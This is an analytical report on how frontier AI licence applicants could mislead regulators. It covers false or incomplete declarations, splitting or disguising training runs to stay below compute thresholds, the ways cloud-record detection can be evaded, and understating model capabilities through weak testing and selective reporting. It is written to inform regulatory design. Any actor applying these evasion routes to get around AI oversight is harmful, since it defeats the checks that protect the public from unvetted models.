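# False declarations and selective disclosure in frontier AI licence applications

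## What an applicant for a frontier AI licence would declare, and how a declaration can mislead

A frontier AI licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. The developer would apply to a public authority, which would base its decision largely on the developer's declarations. These are formal statements of fact or expectation about the size of the planned training run, what the model will probably be able to do and how well the developer will guard it. Medicines and aircraft already need this kind of approval. With AI, the authority would often have to decide before the model exists, and the applicant would know far more about the model than anyone else.

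No international body issues frontier AI licences. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign the call.

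For now, governments rely on disclosure laws in the European Union and some US states, on voluntary frameworks, and on case-by-case orders. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then showed the government its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6, held the model to a limited preview at the government's request, and reportedly got clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in practice. That label is debatable because no statute or published standard underlies the decisions, but the GPT-5.6 case did resemble a licence application, since a company described its model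 and officials decided when the public could have it.

Industry's own arrangements are voluntary too. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord rests on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody has yet filed a formal application for a frontier AI licence, so any account of how applicants would mislead is inferred from published proposals and from licensing in other fields.

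### Two designs for a licence

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed licensing scheme for the United States, with stages borrowed from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft. It would apply to models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeds 10²⁶. The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. If that exceeds the threshold, it files a Training Authorization Application with five parts: the model's design, training data and intended use; a timetable with the exact number of operations; estimates of what the model will be able to do at successive points in training; safety measures; and the security of the sites. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application before training may start, inspectors monitor the training run, and the developer needs a second approval before release.

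The rest of the process depends on the opening report on compute, so a firm that understates its compute never files the other five parts, and the board never meets. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem but argues that spending on this scale is hard to hide.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a British regime with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a separate licence for large data centres, whose operators would have to track their hardware and know their customers. The data centre licence would give the regulator a second source to compare with the developer's own account. That source would be much less useful if the developer and the data centre belonged to the same company.

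Other proposals would introduce licensing in stages or set much lower limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a path from notifying a government of planned training runs, through mandatory risk assessments, to approval in advance, with an international agency monitoring the national regimes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and states would prohibit anything larger. The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

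### What the applicant would declare, and who could check it

Taken together, the proposals would have an applicant describe its hardware and sites, planned training compute, expected capabilities, results from earlier models, and safeguards and security. The declaration must be correct, meaning that what it says is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the applicant should have declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking in much the same way. One set of checks establishes that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer says they are, and another establishes that there are no undeclared uses.

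Hardware and sites are the easiest items to check. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, a few companies make them, and the buildings that house them use a lot of power. An inspector can count the chips at a declared site and compare the count with sales records. It is harder to confirm that a declaration is complete, because the inspector must show that no undeclared site exists. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies combine supply-chain tracking, power data, inspections and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips.

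The hardware sets only a loose limit on planned compute. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 of them running for 60 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Real runs fall well short of that maximum. The total is about 0.8 × 10²⁶ at 30 percent of peak speed and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent, so the same chips over the same two months can end up on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other sensors to narrow the range, but they list estimating the achievable speed for a given workload among the unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes the more modest aim of ruling out chips that could not support a large run, then confirming that the rest are not being used for one. What counts towards the total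 is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask, for instance, whether it should include the computing that produces synthetic training data.

An applicant can only forecast a model's capabilities before the training run, because there is no model to test yet. A reviewer can examine the reasoning behind the forecast, which usually rests on scaling laws (statistical relations between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it). *Certified Safe* adds a later check. The applicant gives a range for each stage of training, and if results fall outside it, the applicant must revise its estimates and may have to tighten security or pause. This is meant to encourage honest forecasts, since one that is too high brings burdensome precautions and one that is too low risks an interruption. But the applicant itself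 runs the tests during training, so it can distort the results to match a false forecast. If the range is wide, which the proposal would tolerate for novel models, the applicant doesn't need to distort the results, because accurate ones will fall within the range anyway.

Claims about earlier models are easier to check, because the models exist and a reviewer with enough access can repeat the reported tests. The reviewer would also need proof that the model being tested is the one the developer described, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate verification problem. Repeating the reported tests would not reveal others that the developer ran and left out. To find those, a reviewer depends on internal records and on staff who are willing to talk.

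What an applicant declares about safeguards and security is partly fact and partly a promise about what it will do later. Inspectors can examine locks, access controls and network monitoring, and under *Certified Safe* the safety measures must demonstrably be in place when training begins. ControlAI would also ask for shutdown procedures. An inspector can confirm that such a procedure exists and works in a drill, but not that the company would use it halfway through a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

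Many of the technical tools for checking a declaration are unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them built on chip features, network taps and sensors, and expect those three to remain possible to circumvent until research advances. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know of a deception and how loyal they are. For some years, a licensing body would probably have reliable information about buildings and chips but take much of the rest on trust.

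### Five ways to mislead

An applicant can abuse that trust without writing down anything untrue. The examples here are invented.

- A false fact. The applicant declares that it will train at one approved site, while it has already booked a second.
- A half-truth, which is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. "Three outside firms reviewed our security" is accurate, and two of the three found serious flaws.
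- A pure omission, which is silence on a matter where nothing the applicant did say becomes misleading as a result. The form has no question about past incidents, and the applicant does not volunteer that an earlier model broke out of its test environment.
- An insincere forecast. The company's own engineers expect the model to solve 70 percent of a set of hacking problems, and the application gives 50 percent. No fact about the model is false yet, because there is no model. The falsehood lies in presenting 50 percent as what the company believes.
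- A true statement left uncorrected after it became false. The compute figure was right in March. In May the company doubled the run and told nobody.

A rule against one of these often does not cover the others. A ban on lying covers false facts. Silence is wrongful only if some rule creates a duty to speak, so whether a pure omission is wrongful depends largely on what the form requires applicants to disclose. Dealing with the doubled run in May requires a continuing duty to update the declaration. Proving that a forecast was insincere requires evidence of what people inside the company thought at the time, which in practice means their messages and internal projections.

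A clause from a British licensing regulation, *False statements made for obtaining licence*, shows how much ordinary wording can fail to cover. A person commits an offence if, to obtain a licence, they make a statement or supply a document or information that they know to be "false in a material particular", or if they do so recklessly and it is false. The penalty is a fine. The offence easily covers the second training site. It might cover the forecast, if a court accepts that the forecast contains a statement about the applicant's beliefs. The half-truth is a harder case because each word of it is true. The offence appears not to cover the pure omission or the failure to update, since it consists in making a statement and the applicant's statement was true when made.

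Tax officers who approve British alcohol wholesalers follow broader guidance. Under *Fit and proper test*, they refuse an application that contains inaccurate or incomplete information if the applicant meant to mislead or conceal, and they revoke an approval if they discover this later. Because the guidance includes incomplete information, it covers some omissions that the criminal clause does not. The applicant may also be prosecuted for an untrue declaration.

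### Materiality and state of mind

A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the recipient's decision, even if it did not change the outcome. A wrong postcode for the head office is false but immaterial. Declaring a compute figure of 0.9 × 10²⁶ instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is clearly material if the threshold is 10²⁶. Materiality is harder to judge when both figures are above the threshold. An applicant that declares 3 × 10²⁶ and plans 4 × 10²⁶ needs a licence either way, but the larger run may produce a more capable model and require stronger security, so the difference could still influence the terms of approval.

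The other variable is what the authority must prove about the person who made the statement. Suppose an executive signs a declaration with a compute figure that turns out to be too low.

- Intent or knowledge: she knew the real figure and signed the false one.
- Recklessness: she signed without caring whether it was true, having asked no one.
- Negligence: she asked, received a figure from an outdated plan, and missed what a reasonably careful person would have noticed.
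- None: she took every reasonable care and the figure was still wrong. Lawyers call liability at this level strict.

The British clause covers the first two. Extending it to lesser degrees of fault would make cases easier to win but would also punish more honest mistakes. Strict liability is tolerable for a count of chips, which a competent firm can get right. For a capability forecast, it would penalise companies for being surprised by their own models, and they would respond by giving ranges too wide to be of any use to the reviewer. Scher and colleagues take an unusual approach to the problem of proof, though for conduct rather than statements. Their draft treaty automatically treats unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

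### When lying pays

The basic arithmetic of deterrence compares the gain from a lie with its expected cost. If *G* is the gain, *p* the probability that the authority detects and punishes the lie, and *F* the penalty, then lying pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

A hypothetical company gets its licence six months early by submitting a false capability forecast, and the head start is worth $500 million. The fine is $1 billion. The authority has a 40 percent chance of discovering that the forecast was false and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of proving that the company knew. The probability of a penalty, *p*, is therefore 20 percent and the expected penalty is $200 million, so the company gains $300 million on average by lying. To remove that profit, the authority would need a fine of $2.5 billion or a *p* of 50 percent. If it no longer had to prove knowledge, *p* would rise only to 40 percent,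 and the company would still gain $100 million on average.

If revoking the licence on detection also costs the company the whole $500 million gain, the break-even fine falls from $2.5 billion to $2 billion. This assumes the authority acts in time, because much of the gain can't be recovered once the company has trained the model and sold access to it for a year.

The break-even fine is the gain from lying, *G*, divided by the chance of detection, *p*, so it depends heavily on which item the applicant lies about. For a gain of $500 million, it is $625 million if the lie is a fictitious data centre with an 80 percent chance of detection, and $10 billion if the lie is an insincere forecast with a 5 percent chance. The items that are hardest for a reviewer to check therefore need the largest fines, and guilt is also hardest to prove on those items.

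A company cannot lose more than its assets, however large the penalty. A developer with $300 million in assets therefore loses at most $300 million, and at a *p* of 20 percent its expected loss is at most $60 million. A company that will fail without the licence has almost nothing to lose by lying to get it. The calculation also treats the company as a single person. Where only the company pays fines, the manager who prepares the application may lose a bonus if it is late but nothing if it is false.

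A developer that its government regards as indispensable may expect ministers to waive the fine or cover it with a rescue. If it puts the chance of that at 50%, the expected penalty in the example falls from $200 million to $100 million. State backing also weakens deterrence, because a fine on a state-owned developer may only move money between public accounts, the gain may be a military or strategic lead that no fine is large enough to offset, and the government that wants the model may also decide what the inspectors see.

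## Splitting a training run to stay below a compute threshold

Most licence proposals would require a licence only above a compute threshold, so a developer could try to avoid applying for one by presenting one large run as several small ones. Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or relabelling computing work so that each part falls below the threshold. The name comes from banking, where customers sometimes break up a cash deposit to avoid a report to the authorities.

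### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the hardware performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accordingly approximates training compute *C* from the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

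*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times a threshold of 10²⁶. The developer could instead declare four runs, each covering a quarter of the tokens. Each run would then use 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, but if each continues from the previous run's weights, the final model is the same.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token, but many large models use only some. If a model uses a tenth, an applicant who enters the total gets a figure ten times higher than one who enters only the active parameters, so an application form has to specify which number to enter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses this difficulty with complex designs and the need for standard methods.

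The Commission also accepts an estimate from the number of chips, their running time and the speed they achieve. An authority could ask for both estimates and compare them. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run in the example would use about 87,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. A developer that declared only one run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations but had booked that many chips for that long would have to explain what the remaining chip time was for.

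The Commission's guidelines allow either estimate to be off by 30 percent. With the same margin at a threshold of 10²⁶, a developer could honestly declare 8 × 10²⁵ for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁶. A licensing body could allow for this error by requiring a short notification well below the licence threshold.

### Detecting a split run

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of the practice. In a sequential split, each job continues training from the previous job's partly trained weights. In a parallel split, several jobs train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In a disguised run, the developer makes training look like other work, such as answering users' queries or simulating the weather.

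Their detection method relies on cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. These companies already record most of the information the method needs: how many chips a customer books and for how long, how fast data moves between machines, and how much data goes in and out. They do not have to read the customer's code or data.

The company first sorts jobs by comparing each job's total compute, speed in operations per second, and bandwidth (the rate at which its machines exchange data) with preset limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two counts as potential training, and a job below all three is cleared. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening limit of 10²⁴ on total compute, a hundred times lower, so that the parts of a split run still exceed it.

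The company then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run side by side and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold or the speed limit, the customer is due for an inspection.

In the example, each of the four runs is 75 times the screening limit. The first two total 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the legal threshold. Since the method includes jobs that a customer has booked but not started, an inspector could arrive before the second run begins.

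The developer would breach the speed limit even sooner. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model would take at least three or four years, which for 10²⁶ operations means roughly 10¹⁸ a second. If the whole run takes 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Splitting it into four runs of 25 days leaves that speed unchanged, so each part runs at about 35 times the limit.

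If the four parts ran side by side, they would have to exchange updates. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates for this model is about a terabyte, and conventional training exchanges one after every step. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in this traffic would leave a large, regular flow of data between jobs that should not need to communicate.

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer trying to disguise a training job can add fake activity to it but cannot remove the computing that training requires. This is persuasive for the three measured quantities, but the method also produces false alarms, because running a finished model for millions of users takes huge amounts of compute too. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the compute a model uses over its working life is within a factor of ten of the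 compute used to train it. Many legitimate jobs would therefore look like potential training, and someone would have to distinguish them from actual training. Seferis and Fist consider the extra inspections manageable because so few companies work at this scale.

Better classification would reduce the number of inspections. *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 proposal on which Seferis and Fist build, called for classifiers that withstand deliberate obfuscation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the defence against split runs fails if customers can hide training from the cloud company's classifier. It also notes that physics limits disguise, because adjusting a model takes about twice as many operations as making a prediction, and so more energy. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested classifiers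 based on physical signals, such as power draw, against several kinds of disguise. A classifier trained on disguised examples recognised most of them, and adding a rule made detection nearly complete even for the hardest kind. The classifier had seen all the tested models in training, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

### When the assumptions fail

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they share records with each other or with a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) supports the first assumption, describing finding more than ten providers with enough capacity as a formidable challenge. But a provider that hosts a quarter of a run needs only a quarter of the capacity, so the duty to report would have to cover smaller companies too.

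Shared records would take longer to establish. According to the same proposal, providers would struggle to combine their data on a job spread across several of them. Seferis and Fist see this as more a political problem than a technical one, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common body and procedure. Until they do, a developer that divides its work between jurisdictions may not leave a complete record in any of them.

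**Several legal identities.** The adding-up step searches one customer's jobs at a time. If four companies under common ownership each book one run, the runs will be added together only if the companies are known to be linked. To establish that link, the authority needs to know who owns each company, who pays its bills and where it gets its weights; verifying its name and address is not enough. In a sequential split, the transfer of weights is probably the best evidence, because each company after the first has to receive a very large file from the previous one.

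Like ControlAI's data centre licence, the method loses most of its value when the developer owns the hardware, unless the authority can install its own meters or inspect the site. This is a serious limitation because many of the companies most likely to need a licence own or control large data centres.

Rahman examines a harder version of the problem, in which a developer spreads its own hardware over many sites that are individually too small to register. Rahman estimates that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though the hardware for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost billions of dollars. The resulting model would be only about as good as one from an efficient conventional run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about two hundred times fewer than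 10²⁶.

Rahman recommends countermeasures that do not depend on cloud records, including the chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers that Scher and colleagues propose for finding undeclared chips. A chip registry, somewhat like nuclear inspectors' accounts of nuclear material, is especially useful here because a dispersed run needs more chips than a concentrated one. Whistleblower rewards are also especially useful because a dispersed run needs more people to install and maintain the equipment. Both measures would work better against companies than against states. Financial investigators could also look for unexplained purchases. Rahman also recommends that registration rules count a chip cluster's memory as well as its speed.

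Chips that keep their own records would also help. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are training, and that inspectors later check these snapshots on a sample of chips. It proves that a developer cannot lower its chance of detection by spreading the same work over more chips. If inspectors check one chip in a hundred and every chip used holds at least one incriminating snapshot, they catch a run on 100 chips about 63 percent of the time and a run on 400 chips about 98 percent of the time. The method works only if the chips have the logging feature and the inspectors' list of chips is complete.

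Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if parallel jobs can train almost independently and combine their results at the end. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale, citing experiments on models of up to a billion parameters. Rahman cites a 2026 model of 72 billion parameters trained over the internet, so their assessment looks dated, although that model is still far from the frontier. A regulator could add up the compute from all of a customer's simultaneous training jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would flag more unrelated projects, which inspectors would have to rule out.

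A strict licensing regime might also make developers more willing to accept long training runs. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody will spend more than about 18 months training a model, because a competitor that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Rahman calculates that this limit is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress but would rise to about two years under a treaty that slowed the whole field. A slow covert run would then be more worthwhile, although inspectors and whistleblowers would also have longer to find it.

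### What counts towards the total

The low figures are false declarations if the legal definition of training compute adds the four runs together, but true if it treats each run separately.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text prints the number as 10 times 26, evidently a misprint. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by stopping just short of it, declaring the model finished and completing it under another name.

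The wording fits the four-run example less well. The later runs continue the original training on more text, which is neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning in the usual sense. They might count as "substantial modification", but the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. A court could still treat the four runs as one original run, and probably should, but the developer could argue otherwise. The bill counts affiliated companies' revenue and spending when determining which developers are large, but its compute definition does not mention affiliates, so it is unclear whether a modification by a sister company would count as one by "the developer".

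The Commission's guidelines are broader. As a general rule, providers must include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and this expressly covers the compute behind any existing weights that a new model starts from. Under such a rule, the second run in the example has a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶, the third 2.25 × 10²⁶ and the fourth 3 × 10²⁶. Only the first is below 10²⁶. (The EU's actual threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵, which every one of the four exceeds.)

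| Computing work | U.S. House of Representatives bill | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Earlier training of inherited weights | Original run included; continued training unclear | Included |
| Producing private synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Included, even for discarded data |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one | Not mentioned | Excluded |
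| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded |

In the Commission's example, if a developer uses another model to generate 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt. *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, excludes versions of a model that the developer abandons. That is reasonable if those versions supplied no weights or data to the final model, but an authority would need records to check this.

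Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model is more contentious. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours counting it and says the Commission's draft guidelines do too, but the final guidelines exclude it. The exclusion does little harm if the teacher has its own licence. Otherwise, a developer could apply for a licence for a small model and never mention the much larger one it learned from.

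Changes of ownership complicate the count further. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it in the EU if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If four unrelated companies each performed one of the runs in the example, the fourth would add exactly a third of the compute already used, so it would not exceed the threshold. A licensing law could avoid this by basing the duty on the model's cumulative compute, regardless of who trained it last.

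### Capability gains that the count misses

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it. Their argument supports using compute as a first filter, but the correlation is loose enough that a developer may get a more capable model without exceeding the threshold or splitting a training run.

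Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes several ways a model's counted training compute can understate its capabilities. Training a model to reason through problems often improves it more per operation than other training at the same stage. Teacher and reward models add capability using compute that some definitions of training compute exclude. The tools and software around a finished model also affect what it can do, without adding to its training compute.

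Training methods also improve, and Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The FRONTIER bill would let an official raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. In Europe, the complaint is instead that the threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

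An authority could add a test based on spending, since splitting a run does not make the chips cheaper. At the $25,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, 87,000 H100s cost more than $2 billion. The FRONTIER bill does use spending, but only to sort developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it would not cover a company that stayed below the threshold, however much that company spent. Spending would work better as a separate test that prompts the authority to ask what a company is training.

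### Making the split itself an offence

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers have long tried to avoid the report by making several smaller transactions. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31, makes it a crime to structure a transaction to evade that requirement, even if the cash is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The section also covers anyone who, for the same purpose, causes a bank to file no report or to file one with a material omission or misstatement. In an AI law, a similar clause would apply to a developer that misleads its cloud provider into giving the regulator a false record.

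A separate rule, the *Aggregation* provision in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires banks to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. A one-day window would be useless for training runs, which last months. A better rule for compute would add up the compute used in successive runs on the same weights, with no time limit.

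Banks also face the problem of multiple identities. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they share an owner. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the businesses share staff and premises or pay each other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports $11,000. An AI law could reverse the presumption and treat companies under common control as one developer unless they prove otherwise, since there are only a handful of applicants and far more is at stake.

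In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much the offender must know. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000. Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it, but he argued that he did not know it was illegal to split the money up.

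The Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four. The penalty then applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required proof that he knew his structuring was unlawful. It pointed out that people may split cash for reasons that are not especially wicked. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought it enough that a person knew of the reporting requirement and set out to defeat it.

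After the decision, many pending cases had to end because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a page in its manual for prosecutors. Convicted defendants also challenged their convictions. Within the year, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". From 23 September 1994, prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

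The amended anti-structuring law is the better model for AI. Developers have ordinary reasons to divide training: a data centre fails, a cloud contract ends, or a team decides to continue training an older model on new data. Requiring prosecutors to prove a purpose to evade the threshold protects these developers. Requiring them to prove that the developer knew about the anti-structuring rule would mainly protect those who avoided legal advice. Purpose is hard to prove without internal messages, so the offence should supplement a broad rule for counting compute. That rule would require developers to declare the combined total whatever their reason for splitting the work, and the offence would cover arrangements that the rule did not foresee.

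The US Treasury once considered making banks tell their customers that structuring was illegal, then withdrew the proposal. A licensing body with a few dozen applicants could put a similar notice about splitting runs on the application form. It could also require the applicant to confirm that the declared run does not continue, feed into or share weights with any undeclared one. In the example, a developer that confirmed this for any of its four runs would make a false statement of fact, and the authority could pursue that statement without proving why the developer split the training.

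## Understating capabilities and choosing which test results to report

An applicant that has declared its compute honestly must still state what the model will be able to do, and capabilities are much easier to understate than compute. Before training, the applicant can only forecast them. Once the model exists, the applicant chooses how to test it and which results to submit.

### Why an honest forecast can be far off

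A developer usually starts its forecast with small models. It trains several, each with more compute than the last, and measures their loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute *C* grows:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ

*E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the developer fits *A* and *b* to the small runs. Suppose the removable part of the loss is 0.20 at 10²⁴ operations and shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, so that it would be 0.128 at 10²⁶ operations. If it shrinks by a quarter instead, it would be about 0.113. With an *E* of 1.7, the two forecasts of total loss differ by less than 1 percent.

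A licensing body cares more about whether a model can break into a bank's computers than about the model's loss, and forecasts go wrong in predicting ability from loss. If a hack needs 50 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98.6 to 99.3 percent raises its success rate from about 50 to about 70 percent.

In the earlier example of an insincere forecast, the application predicted a score of 50 percent on a set of hacking problems where the engineers expected 70 percent. If the problems were like this hack, the company could produce that gap by lowering one assumption by 0.7 percentage points, and no reviewer could call the lower assumption unreasonable. The forecaster must also guess how much the model will gain from reinforcement learning and from the software around it, some of which won't exist when the company applies.

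People with no licence at stake also get such forecasts wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outside evaluators estimated that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled by October. An authority could not infer that anyone had lied from the gap between a forecast of 1.2 and an outcome of 2 alone.

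Checking the forecast in a licence application would require a second forecast, the one the company used for its own decisions. Developers keep such forecasts. Anthropic showed its outside evaluators forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. If a company predicted a score of 70 percent on a test in the memo that justified a chip order, but 50 percent in its application, it would have to explain the difference. US securities law already has tests for forecasts that their makers did not believe.

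A series of forecasts would also help. If a developer's errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, six low forecasts in a row would happen by chance one time in 64. But the errors are probably not independent, since a whole field can underestimate progress together. An authority should therefore compare each applicant's record with those of other developers.

### Real tests that give low scores

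If the model already exists and the developer must state on the form how many of the hacking problems it solves, the developer can lower the answer in several ways without reporting a false number.

An applicant can understate a model's capabilities by giving it few attempts at each problem. A model that solves a certain problem in 3 percent of attempts will probably fail if it gets one try. Its chance of at least one success rises to about 26 percent with 10 tries and about 95 percent with 100, provided the tries are independent. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. For an attacker who can make 100 tries, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in all 100.

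The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, warned of this in a July 2026 research briefing on cyber risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests may underestimate a model's cyber risks and so misjudge whether it should be released. The institute wants every estimate of a new model's cyber risk to be read alongside the compute budget that produced it. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so an applicant could plausibly cite cost as a reason for running less informative ones.

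Usage logs would reveal whether a test was run with too few attempts or too little compute, because they record both for each problem. An authority could also ask for the score at several compute budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The authority could then compare the test budget with the compute the developer's own staff use. Peter Wildeford, an analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their models as outsiders do. That is a loose guess, but even if the true ratio were a hundredth of that, an ordinary benchmark run would be a poor guide to what the company's staff can get out of a model.

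Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or training it briefly on similar problems. A developer could test the bare model and report the result, while its engineers use the same model with software that lets it run programs and correct its errors. Comparing the configuration files for the test with those for everyday internal use would reveal the difference.

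Evaluators can also question the developer directly. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes an "assurance checklist" in its *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI answered the checklist before releasing GPT-5, and METR said the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A checklist relies on the developer's word, but it turns an undisclosed choice into a statement that can be false. For example, an applicant that ticks "we tested with our best available tools" when it did not has lied about a fact.

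A developer can also submit an early checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved before training finished. Developers often do this for innocent reasons, since testers need time and companies want to release the finished model quickly. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on 23 September. A later METR report called the snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR gave the date and identified the snapshot, so readers could allow for both. An applicant that left them out would be passing off an old result as a current one. The training log would record when the developer saved the snapshot and how much training followed, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether the tested model was the released one.

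Choosing which test results to report gives applicants even more room to understate a model's capabilities. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran only a small number of its own tests. A less forthcoming applicant with 212 scores could report only the 12 that made its model look weakest.

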